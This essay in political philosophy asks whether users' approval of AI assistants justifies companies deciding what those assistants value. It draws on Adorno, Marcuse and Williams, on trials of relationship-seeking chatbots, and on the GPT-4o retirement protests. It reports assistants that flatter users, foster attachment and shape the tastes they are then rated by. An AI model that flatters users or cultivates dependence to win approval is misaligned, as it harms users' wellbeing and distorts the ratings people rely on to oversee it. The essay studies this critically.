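The formula is stricter than their description of it. They present the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but Δ(t) measures how far the user is from the baseline, however slow the change was. The sum also keeps growing after the user has stopped changing. If an assistant shifts someone's taste by 0.02 on some scale and the shift lasts, it will use up a budget of 1 after fifty steps, although it influenced the person only once. The piano teacher whose pupils love Bach for the rest of their lives would also exceed almost any budget.

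Kanwal and Tran can avoid this by choosing another baseline, and they suggest that in education it might be a human tutor. But then what counts as influence depends on the baseline. For Ana's app, the baseline could be no app, a rival's app or a patient friend who tells her to go out more. Each would permit different changes in her, and the mathematics cannot determine which is right.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints are "not uniquely correct", and they leave others to settle the baseline, the tolerances and the ways of measuring preferences. They also accept that comparing a user with an undisturbed version of themselves works badly if that version is already addicted or violent. Their proposal requires designers to write down choices they would otherwise make without noticing, but it has not solved the grounding problem.

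### When the assistant joins in the reflection

Reflection is a useful check on an influence only if it is reasonably independent of that influence. But Ana may do her reflecting with the app. If she tells it she may be relying on it too much, its reply becomes part of how she thinks about the question.

The reply could do her good. An assistant may be the only one awake, and it could explain how companion apps make money more clearly than her sister can. OpenAI's guidance is aimed at this sort of help. But Cheng and colleagues found that many people described a sycophantic model as objective or fair, so Ana might not notice if the app was flattering her. She might also leave it entirely to the app to decide whether she relies on it too much. That is partly a value judgement, and Sharma and colleagues classify delegating moral and other value judgements to an assistant as a way in which users'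 judgements can cease to be their own.

A flattering partner seems to be the sort of thing Christman's second condition should exclude, but it is hard to tell whether the partner flattered. A company could give volunteers the same kinds of facts about their own use, such as their hours, how those hours have grown and what the company earns from them. It could then randomly assign them to think the facts over alone, with a friend or with the assistant, and record a week later whether they still approved of how they use the assistant.

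If the people who had consulted the assistant approved far more often than the other groups, their endorsement would be weak evidence that the need was their own. The other groups could still be wrong, since friends can be jealous of a chatbot and people who think alone can miss things. If all the groups approved at similar rates, the company would have a much better reason to trust Ana's approval than her five-star rating gives it. The company would still have to look at her sleep and her calendar to find out whether the app was harming her.

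## Needs that fail to deliver what they promise

Ana's sleep and calendar could also show whether the app gives her what she hoped for. Ana sets the standard here, so the question doesn't require a view of a better society or a theory of what everyone must have. Adorno suggested criticising needs this way in 1942, in a series of discussions that Marcuse also took part in.

### Adorno's theses

That summer the exiled members of the Institute for Social Research held a seminar in Los Angeles on the theory of needs. According to New Left Review's *Introduction to 'Theory of Needs'*, the playwright Bertolt Brecht and the composer Hanns Eisler were among the guests at a preliminary meeting at the Adornos' home on 30 June. The American economy was growing at nearly 20 per cent a year because of defence spending. Friedrich Pollock, the institute's economist, asked whether state-planned capitalism,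 either Hitler's or that of Roosevelt's New Deal, could end economic crises and satisfy the needs of the masses. Marcuse feared that capitalism might then do what socialists had expected only socialism to do, and when he asked how to stop it, Pollock wrote down the answer as "Don't know".

Marcuse seems to have developed his later theory of false needs to explain what would still be wrong with capitalism once it had fed people, since it may seem strange to want to stop it from feeding them.

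At the June meeting Adorno wanted to understand historically how "genuine" needs differ from "false" ones, but two months later he rejected the distinction. His *Theses on Need* (1942), presented at the third seminar, begins with hunger. If hunger were a purely natural drive, he wrote, locusts would satisfy it, but people are hungry for food that doesn't disgust them, and what disgusts them depends on their history. Nobody can therefore separate the natural part of a need from the social part and call the natural part true. He also rejected the division into deep and superficial needs. He considered a Beethoven symphony under the conductor Arturo Toscanini no better than an entertainment film, because monopoly had taken over both.

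Adorno concluded that theory cannot sort needs in advance into authentic and fabricated ones. He mocked the idea of commissions that would classify people's needs and then give them Gershwin records in place of part of their bread ration. He rejected tribunals to judge needs more firmly than Marcuse did.

But Adorno did not conclude that all needs are sound. He wrote that the needs people call superficial are "oriented toward a fulfillment which at the same time betrays them," so they go unsatisfied. People flee from monotonous work into amusements that repeat the monotony, a complaint he and Horkheimer soon made about films at greater length. He thought criticism should start from this contradiction, not from a ranking of needs.

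Adorno broke his own rule against sorting needs in advance. In the same theses, he called it absurd to think that a revolutionary society would want the film star Hedy Lamarr's bad acting or Campbell's bad soups, with no evidence beyond his own taste.

He did, however, describe a way of finding out. If an economy satisfied all needs without conditions, including those capitalism had produced, he expected the needs themselves to change. This would require a revolution, but unlike Marcuse's appeal to what free people would choose, it doesn't require anyone to remove the false needs first.

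### Letting the person set the standard

A more modest test needs no revolution. A need is self-defeating if three things are true of it:

1. The person seeks something in satisfying the need.
2. The person satisfies it.
3. What they sought regularly remains unmet, by their own standard.

A shipwrecked sailor who drinks seawater satisfies his urge to drink but ends up thirstier. We can see that something has gone wrong without having an opinion about how sailors ought to live, because the seawater fails by the sailor's own standard, which is whether it quenches his thirst. That standard is different from how he feels at the time, since the first mouthful may well be a relief.

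Under this criterion, the same activity can pass for one person and fail for another, so it involves no list of true needs. Suppose two women play the same slot machine every Friday and lose about the same amount. One plays to pay off her debts, so her need to play defeats itself, while the other wants an exciting evening and gets one. Fitzgerald's demand that every claim about needs name an end is easy to meet here, because each woman names her own. The criterion also differs from reflective endorsement, since the first woman could think carefully about her gambling, approve of it and still be in debt.

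The man who takes vitamin pills for his baldness also has a self-defeating need, but only until he finds out that the pills don't work. In the cases that worried Adorno, people go on wanting the thing after it has disappointed them.

*The Concept of Need in the Thought of Theodor Adorno* (Nevasto, 2019) gives this reading some support. It discusses a passage in which Adorno attacks escapist films for not turning their backs on ordinary life "energetically enough". Adorno objects to the films' failure to provide the escape they offer, not to the wish to escape. Nevasto takes him to be judging the films by a standard internal to the need.

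Nevasto also shows that Adorno used other standards. Adorno criticised the market for failing to provide adequate housing, which he treated as an objective interest, and he wrote that people's needs can aim at things they do not need. Nevasto argues that purely internal criticism could not show how a society fails people if that society had also shaped their hopes. A viewer who has learned to expect nothing from films will never be disappointed by them. So the criterion adopts only one part of Adorno's thinking.

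A second complication is that people may not know what they are seeking. Nevasto's simplest example is someone who feels hungry because of an inflamed stomach and needs medicine, not food. He also suggests that a gambler may see his habit as a mere desire because he finds it too painful to admit that he is seeking esteem or human contact. This could explain why people keep wanting what disappoints them, but it again leaves room for the critic's own opinions. Anyone who says that the gambler "really" wants esteem should be able to cite evidence the gambler could recognise, such as that he loses interest in betting whenever things go well at work.

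### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek or continue it. The two normally go together, but a smoker can crave every cigarette long after he has stopped enjoying them. If he smokes for pleasure, his need is self-defeating, because smoking no longer gives him any.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for the same split in people who talk to AI. They recruited 2,028 British adults, representative of the census in age, gender and race, to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to versions of the model that either avoided a relationship with the user or sought one to different degrees.

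The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They had trained the vector on pairs of answers, one friendly and self-revealing, the other formal and distant. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions and claim experiences of its own, and subtracting it made the model cold. A written instruction would have been simpler, but participants could have got the model to ignore it. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own lives or British government policy, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

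After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Only about half of that change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by roughly three points over the month, and the rest came from people growing fonder of the relationship-avoiding ones.

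Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every Friday the researchers asked participants how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Sadness rose by about two points a week overall, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. By the end, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version also rated themselves about six points more likely than the others to seek AI companionship in future, after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no such effect a month later.

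The relationship-seeking versions did not discernibly improve people's emotional or social health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on matters such as depression, anxiety and loneliness. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small average effects. People did feel slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but the effect shrank over the month.

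Ratings of helpfulness differed from ratings of engagement. People found the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout. The topic mattered more, with conversations about personal matters rated less helpful over the weeks compared with the policy debates. This result is the most relevant to the criterion, since people who talk about a personal problem usually want help with it.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting rose or fell:

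| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45 per cent | 14 per cent |
| **Liking fell** | 23 per cent | 18 per cent |

The 23 per cent of people who came to want the model more while liking it less fit the pattern of a self-defeating need, but twice as many came to both want it and like it more. People were also grouped only by the direction of change, so a tiny drop in liking counted as much as a steep one.

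The trial also bears on whether assistants create their own demand, because talking to a relationship-seeking model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship even as they found the model itself less engaging. The model might look successful to a company that counted returning users, but ratings collected after a month would show a decline. Companies usually train on ratings of single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues found that these ratings overestimate how much people will later like a relationship-seeking model.

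The trial provides only limited evidence. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was far smaller than the leading assistants. The researchers paid participants and told them when to talk, so nobody could show wanting by coming back unprompted, although 44 per cent did stay to say goodbye when they could have just finished. The researchers measured "wanting" only with the question about sadness, and people often feel sad when a holiday ends but don't crave another.

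The trial's most serious weakness as a test of the criterion is that it did not establish what participants were hoping for. Many may have wanted only the fee, in which case unchanged loneliness would not mean that the model had failed to deliver what it promised them. A more direct test would ask new users of a companion app on the first day what they hoped for, and ask them a year later whether they had got it.

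The results also concern a fairly uncommon use of chatbots. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support and fewer for companionship.

### Products their users would rather not have

A person can get exactly what they want from a product and still wish nobody had invented it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much money they would want to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question, supposing the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to stop. Finally, they asked students how much it would be worth to them for all the participants at their university,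 themselves included, to stop together. Real payments depended on the answers, which gave students a reason to be honest.

| Average answer from current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted in return for stopping alone | $55 | $47 |
| Wanted in return for stopping when others might stop too | $39 | $37 |
| Would pay for everyone to stop, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use something because others use it, though they would prefer it not to exist. Among users who wanted everyone on campus to stop using the app, 76 per cent on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5 per cent of students said they would prefer a world without Maps, a non-social app used for comparison.

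The share of users who appear trapped depends on the question. In the choices about money, 60 per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Four weeks without TikTok on one campus is a much smaller change than a world without it. Students may also be more anxious about missing out than their parents are.

The students' need for Instagram is not self-defeating, because they use it to avoid missing things and it works. But the platform also produced the danger of missing out, much as the glazier produced the broken windows. The self-defeat criterion does not capture this because it takes the person's situation as given. The usual measures of what a product is worth to its customers do the same. According to *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), the journal version of the experiment, they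 treat everyone else's use as fixed.

In the closest thing to such a test for AI assistants, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child. The amount rose by more than 60 per cent as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 per cent. Yet 44 per cent of parents said they would prefer a ban on AI tools for all students. The researchers told some parents about a field experiment in which students who had used unrestricted AI later did markedly worse in tests without it. In that group, 57 per cent preferred a world without AI for students, but they were willing to pay just as much for their own child.

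One parent wrote of letting a teenager use AI "so he can keep up with his peers", which is close to the students' reason for staying on Instagram. But these parents were judging a tool for their children in a competitive setting, and they gave up nothing by saying they would like a ban. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which adults say how much they would pay for everyone, themselves included, to lose their AI assistants.

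The answer probably varies with the use. Chen loses nothing when his neighbour also has her letters translated, so for him an assistant is more like Maps. But if a job applicant's rivals all send polished letters written by an assistant, the applicant may have to do the same, even though all of them might have preferred to keep writing their own.

### What the criterion lets pass

Falling enjoyment is not enough to make a need self-defeating, because most harmless pleasures fade. People tire of songs they once played every day, and nobody has cheated them. Kirk and colleagues raise a similar point about marriage, where attachment can healthily deepen as the first excitement wears off. They answer that a good marriage brings other benefits as it matures, whereas their participants felt less understood by the model as the weeks passed. That answer is reasonable for people who wanted understanding,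 but for people who wanted a pleasant ten minutes, gradually losing interest is no different from tiring of a song.

Some people seek only distraction, and get it. If a nurse watches a quiz show to stop thinking about the ward, and it works, her need has delivered what it promised. Adorno might say that she really wanted a life she didn't have to escape from, and perhaps she would agree. But if she wouldn't, he is substituting his purpose for hers, and so relying again on a list of true needs. The criterion therefore can't count her need for the quiz show as false, nor the need for much of the other entertainment that Adorno despised.

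A company can also define what its users want so narrowly that no need ever counts as failing. If it claims that people only want to open its app, for example, everyone who opens it gets what they wanted. What people said they wanted beforehand is better evidence than a description chosen afterwards to fit the result.

A family that wants a spotless house for very little money may get exactly that by underpaying a cleaner. Marcuse could call this need false because it perpetuates injustice, but it does not meet the self-defeat criterion, since the family gets everything it wanted. I think this limitation matters less than it seems to, because the injustice lies in the cleaner's wages, and people can object to those without a theory of the family's needs. But it does mean that the criterion cannot support the political criticism Marcuse wanted from the idea of false needs.

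### What Ana, Ben and Chen were looking for

Suppose that when Ana installed the app, she texted her sister that it would keep her company until she got to know people in town. A year later she knows nobody there. By her own standard, her need for the app has failed to deliver what it promised, even though she enjoys the chats and has given the app five stars. This doesn't show that the app is to blame, since she might have met nobody without it. If she had texted only that she wanted to fall asleep more easily, and she now does, the need would have delivered what it promised.

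She can't tell which it is from the trial of relationship-seeking models, because unlike the participants she chose her app and isn't paid to use it, and their responses varied. Based on the trial, though, she could watch for whether she minds missing a night more than she used to while enjoying the chats less.

Ben wanted to get rid of a chore, and he did. But he presumably also sent the letter about his friend's father to show the friend that he cared. If the friend recognises an assistant's phrasing and feels fobbed off, the letter has failed to do that. It hasn't failed if Ben only wanted to have sent something, though that may seem sad to other people.

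Chen wants to know what his landlord and the tax office are asking of him. A correct translation gives him all he wanted, but a wrong one fails by his own standard, even while he is still pleased with it.

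## What users' satisfaction can justify

Even if Ana, Ben and Chen all got what they were looking for, it wouldn't follow that the companies behind their assistants have a right to decide what those assistants value. That conclusion also requires the last premise of the argument from satisfaction, that meeting people's needs supports a company's claim to decide. But a person can enjoy a newspaper every morning without thinking that its owner should choose which opinions it favours.

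### Acceptance as a fact and authority as a right

If a man comes to the door on the first of every month and says the landlord sent him, the tenants will pay him as long as they believe it. Their belief explains why he gets the money, but he is entitled to it only if the landlord really sent him.

The German sociologist Max Weber studied authority as a matter of belief. Rossi (2024) points out in *Critical Responsiveness* that this approach helps social scientists explain why people obey, but leaves open whether they have good reason to. Philosophers usually ask whether they do, often using standards that ignore what the people concerned believe. Rossi wants to combine the two approaches, so that people's acceptance counts after acceptance that rests on bad grounds has been filtered out.

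A five-star rating shows that a user likes the product. It doesn't show even acceptance in Weber's sense, since most users have probably never considered who should decide how bluntly an assistant contradicts them. Suppose a company asked them, and most said they were happy for the company to decide.

### Williams's critical theory principle

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) explained why even that answer might not settle the matter. *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, a collection of his essays published in 2005, starts from the first problem of politics, how to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation. A tyrant can create order by terrorising people, but the solution then becomes part of the problem. Williams concluded that a state claiming authority owes each of its subjects a justification, and that its power alone cannot provide one.

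Rulers can get around this demand by training people to accept whatever justification they offer. Williams therefore added the critical theory principle, named after the Frankfurt School's term for its own work. Under this principle, people's agreement with a justification does not count if that agreement was "produced by" the coercive power the justification is meant to defend.

Applied to assistants, the argument would run as follows:

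1. A company has the power to decide what its assistant values.
2. It cites users' acceptance to justify having that power.
3. The same power produced their acceptance.
4. Therefore their acceptance does not justify the power.

The third step is a claim about causes, so it requires no list of true needs. Someone could accept it while thinking that Ana's need for her app is healthy, or that all talk of false needs is nonsense. Marcuse had to say what people really need before he could discount their contentment, but the grounding objection doesn't defeat Williams's principle, because Williams had to know only how their acceptance came about.

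*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2021) identifies the underlying fault as circular reasoning. If a school teaches its pupils that their teachers are always right, they cannot use that lesson as evidence that the teachers are right. Rossi compares the fault to a journal editor relying on a scholar to review her own paper. The review might be accurate, but the editor would be reckless to trust it.

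The scholar's paper might also be excellent. The argument removes one justification for the company's power but does not affect any others. A company could say, for example, that its staff understand the model better than anyone else does, and critics would have to answer that claim separately.

### Influence without coercion

Williams was writing about states, which can imprison people. In an essay on freedom in the same book, he used "coercion" broadly to mean "the intentional obstructive activities of other people". A company that gives people a taste for flattering answers doesn't obstruct them. Aytac points out that even indoctrination by a state usually depends on force at some point, since the state can compel parents to send their children to its schools. The makers of Ana's app have no such power over her, so the principle as Williams worded it doesn't apply to them.

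He also thought that rulers who coerce people and claim that it would be wrong to fight back owe those people a justification. No company tells its users that it would be wrong to leave. It therefore seems fair to ask less of a company than of a government.

But circular reasoning is a fault whether or not anyone used force. Rossi argues that the principle should cover power that isn't coercive, and Geoffrey Hawthorn's introduction to Williams's book restates it without the word "coercive". If a company cites its users' approval as a reason why it should decide what assistants value, people can ask whether that justification is circular.

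This wider version of the principle is more controversial. Rossi discusses the political theorists Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, who defend Weber's view that power can be legitimate even when it produces its own acceptance. Most lasting institutions produce some of their own acceptance. For example, public libraries turn children into readers who later vote to fund libraries. It would be absurd to ignore those votes, but libraries, like the piano teacher, can also be justified by reasons that don't depend on the gratitude they produce. The wider principle is reasonable if it rules out only the circular part of a justification.

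Failing the test does not prove that anyone has been wronged. In Aytac's main example, people support a state because they identify with its rulers, and they identify with them because of how the state uses its power over some other group. The state's power has helped produce their support without coercing them. Aytac concludes that the principle detects badly grounded beliefs, not domination.

### How much influence is enough

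Williams admitted that the difficulty is deciding when acceptance is "produced by" power. In a passage of *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that Aytac quotes, he considered a person who discovers that "the sole reason" they accept a moral claim is that somebody's power made them accept it. If only such cases count, the principle will hardly ever apply to assistants. Chen may approve of his assistant's manner partly because he has grown used to it, but he also approves of it because he can now read his letters. If any influence were enough, the principle would discount the approval of anyone who had seen an advertisement. Rossi would discount acceptance only when the distortion is significant, but does not specify how significant it must be.

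It may be better to measure the influence than to set a threshold. The company could adapt the six-month experiment that could show whether an assistant changes its users' taste. It would give some users its normal assistant and others an equally capable one that was not trained on anyone's approval, then ask both groups whether they were content for the company to decide what its assistants value. If 80 per cent of people with the normal assistant and 60 per cent of the others said yes, training on approval would account for 20 percentage points, and the company should not cite those. If the figures were 80 and 78, it would have to discount only 2 points.

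The experiment couldn't identify which individuals the training had won over, and it would miss influences that reached both groups, such as the company's advertising. But it would measure how much acceptance the training produced, instead of leaving people to argue about the word "produced". Experiments have shown that assistants can change people's judgements, so the third step of the argument is plausible, but without that measurement nobody knows how much acceptance it would discount.

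### The case for taking users at their word

Users can leave an AI assistant more easily than citizens can leave a government. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can open Claude or Gemini within a minute, and a company that annoys enough people will lose them to its rivals. Users also complain, and sometimes the company gives in, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. If a company had manufactured its users' tastes, they would be unlikely to turn against its product within days.

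Many uses are also clearly valuable. When an assistant helps Chen pay the correct tax on time, or helps a programmer get code to run, the result is enough to explain why they are pleased, without a theory of society.

Above all, somebody has to decide how assistants behave, and if users' approval doesn't count, the decision passes to people who claim to know better, such as regulators, academics or a company's own ethics staff. These people also hold opinions that institutions have shaped, and they don't have to live Ana's life. A company that follows its users' ratings is at least listening to the people it affects.

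Most of this is right, and critics should discount approval much less for uses like Chen's than for uses like Ana's. But the freedom to leave protects users less when rival assistants have the same fault. If companies all train their assistants on user approval, someone who leaves one flattering assistant may well end up with another. Leaving is also harder for someone attached to one particular model.

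The worry about handing power to someone else is only partly justified. Williams's principle takes a justification away from whoever holds power without giving the power to anyone else. A regulator who wanted to decide instead would face the same test. The principle also doesn't stop Ana from using whatever app she likes. But it doesn't settle who should decide, and critics who reject users' approval as the answer still need to propose another.

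### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice taken away a model that some of its users loved. On 7 August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* reported that many users said they had received no warning. They protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and on 12 August Sam Altman announced that the model was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). It returned only for paying subscribers.

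That September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. More protests followed. Fortune (2026) reports that thousands of messages about the model arrived in the chat during a podcast interview with Altman. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. Developers could still use an older version, but Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the version that gave them the model as it was in ChatGPT.

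OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust how warm they were. It added that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

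That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default, restricted it to paying customers and started switching some emotional conversations to other models. If the figure covers all users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o. This resembles the circle of retroactive need in reverse, because a supplier made something harder to get and then cited low demand. Still, many subscribers who could have chosen it presumably preferred the newer models.

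In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes. One user had a companion called Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Lai argues that such users could not simply leave, because they didn't believe their companion could exist anywhere else.

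Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29 per cent mentioned users' rights, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has only begun to check the results. People who post under a protest hashtag are also unlikely to be typical users.

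Some observers thought GPT-4o's training had led users to defend it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. The paper suggests interpreting the protest as grief rather than as a rational assessment of what the new model could do. But grieving people can still be right about what they have lost, and many posts were about work or rights. Nobody has tested whether GPT-4o's training caused the protest.

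If OpenAI's training produced the protesters' love of GPT-4o, that love is poor evidence that the model was good for them, and OpenAI cannot use it to justify its authority. But the protesters were rejecting OpenAI's decision. Williams's principle discounts support for the powerful when their own power has produced it, but it doesn't give them the right to ignore a protest. If OpenAI had told users that their attachment didn't count because its training had caused it, the company would have been using one effect of its power to justify having more.

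OpenAI did not claim that people had no real need for GPT-4o. Whether it acted as the kind of tribunal Marcuse rejected depends partly on its reasons. One protester thought it had, and compared the company to a tyrannical parent who says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!" Yet the reasons OpenAI gave in January were like those of a shop that stops stocking a product because it sells slowly.

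Other decisions came closer to judging what users needed. OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and switching models during emotional conversations overrode the user's choice. That may be justified when someone is in danger, but the company is still deciding what that person needs at that moment. Retiring GPT-4o was also more final than a shop's decision to stop selling a product, because other companies could still build products on an older version of the model, but not on the one ChatGPT's users had known.

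OpenAI would probably have shown users more respect by keeping GPT-4o available for longer. Lai found that posts about losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights, which suggests that people objected both to the change and to how OpenAI made it. Two weeks is very little notice for someone who has confided in a model for over a year. If OpenAI believed that GPT-4o was harming some users, it owed them an explanation and the evidence. If it didn't, it could have given paying adults several more months and told them how the model's training might have contributed to their attachment.

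Respecting users does not require a company to run a model forever, though. Old models take money and staff time to run, and continuing to supply something harmful because people ask for it is a poor way to respect them.

### Evidence that would restore weight to satisfaction

Users' approval is good evidence that an assistant serves them well if they would probably not approve of one that served them badly. Suppose 90 per cent of users approve of an assistant that serves them well, and 30 per cent approve of one that serves them badly. Approval is then three times as likely when the assistant serves them well. If training on ratings raises the 30 per cent to 80, approval is only about 1.1 times as likely, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. Companies could find out in several ways whether their users' approval is better evidence than that.

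A company could test whether approval survives a break by paying a random group of users to stop for two months and then asking whether they wanted the assistant back. A break would expose the effect on Bob, who loses his taste for conspiracy theories when the system stops influencing him. If Ana still wanted her app after two months without it, nightly habit alone would not explain her approval. A break can't detect lasting changes, however. Some GPT-4o users were still protesting weeks after OpenAI forced a break on them, but those who had stopped missing the model had no reason to post.

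Another test is to tell users whose ratings the company used to train the assistant, what kinds of answers those ratings rewarded, and what the company earns when users keep coming back. This test is the closest to Williams's own concern, which was whether people would still have a reason to accept something once they knew why they accepted it. If users still approved, their approval would at least not depend on ignorance of how the company had influenced them. They could still be under that influence, though, since warnings failed to protect people from biased writing assistants.

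People could also try real alternatives. Many of the GPT-4o protesters had done this to some extent. They had used GPT-5 and disliked it, so they were not simply attached to the only model they knew. But both models came from the same company, and people tried the second while angry about losing the first. In a fairer trial, users would spend a month with each of several assistants, in random order and without knowing who made them. At least one assistant should be noticeably franker than the rest, and each should have access to the user's earlier conversations. If most people chose their old assistant again, the argument that they are free to leave would be much stronger. If they usually chose whichever one they had used last, familiarity would be the better explanation.

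A company could compare users' ratings with results the users had named in advance, such as Chen's bills or Ana's hope of getting to know people in town. If satisfied users achieved their aims more often than dissatisfied ones, ratings would be a reasonable guide to benefit for that kind of use. Finding this for tax letters would not show that ratings are a good guide to whether an app helps with loneliness.

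All of this evidence concerns whether assistants benefit people. To learn whether users accept its authority to make decisions about assistants, a company would have to ask them directly, after explaining how it makes those decisions and who else could make them. For example, it could ask whether the company, the user or a public body should decide when an assistant discourages someone from relying on it. The answers would carry more weight if the company first promised to follow them, even if users wanted someone else to decide.
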